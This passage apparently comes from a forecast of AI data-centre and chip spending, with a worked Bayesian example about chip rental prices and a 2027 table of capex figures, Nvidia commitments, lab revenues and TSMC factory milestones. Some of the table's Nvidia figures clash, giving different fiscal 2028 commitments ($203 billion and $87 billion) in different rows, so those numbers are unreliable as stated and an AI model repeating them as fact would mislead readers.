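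The second measurement is the rental price of existing chips. A power shortage makes working machines scarcer and raises their rent, whereas weak demand lowers it. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks the two causes equally likely, and expects rents to rise in 80 per cent of power shortages but only 10 per cent of cases of weak demand. If rents rise, the probability that a power shortage is the cause becomes 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 per cent. The distinction matters for the forecast because a power shortage in 2027 could push spending into later years, while weak demand would probably reduce it in 2030 as well.

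### What to check during 2027

The months below assume companies keep to their usual reporting schedules. Forecasters should write down the likelihood of each possible result before it arrives, since almost any result can seem predictable afterwards.

| When | What to check | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | TSMC's capex plan for 2027 | $82 billion |
| Late January to early February | Hyperscalers' final 2026 capex, which fixes the threefold threshold | $730 billion |
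| Late January to early February | Hyperscalers' first guidance for 2027 | $1.1 trillion and $900 billion |
| Late February | Nvidia's commitments for fiscal 2028, and its support for neoclouds since Huang's return | $203 billion; $32 billion of neocloud agreements |
| February to March | Anthropic's full-year results, and whether it ends its SpaceX contract, which allows 90 days' notice from early 2027 | $81 billion run rate in October 2026 |
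| April to May | Whether Microsoft has received its late capacity, and whether lending terms have eased | $5 billion shortfall; 50–60% of a chip's price |
| By the end of June | Start of production at TSMC's new 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, and six-month change in H200 rents | TSMC's schedule; January's rent on the same index |
| Late July | Revised capex guidance, and the backlog Microsoft expects to book within a year | January's guidance; $200 billion |
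| Late August | Nvidia's commitments for fiscal 2029 | $87 billion for fiscal 2028 a year earlier |
| September | OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate, and production at TSMC's second Arizona factory | $121 billion; TSMC's schedule |
| Late October | Hyperscalers' first comments on 2028 capex | Growth of about 30% a year |
| November | Nvidia's commitments for fiscal 2029 | $270 billion |
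| December | Gigawatts the four hyperscalers and SpaceX have switched on during the year | 16 for the four; 10 for SpaceX |
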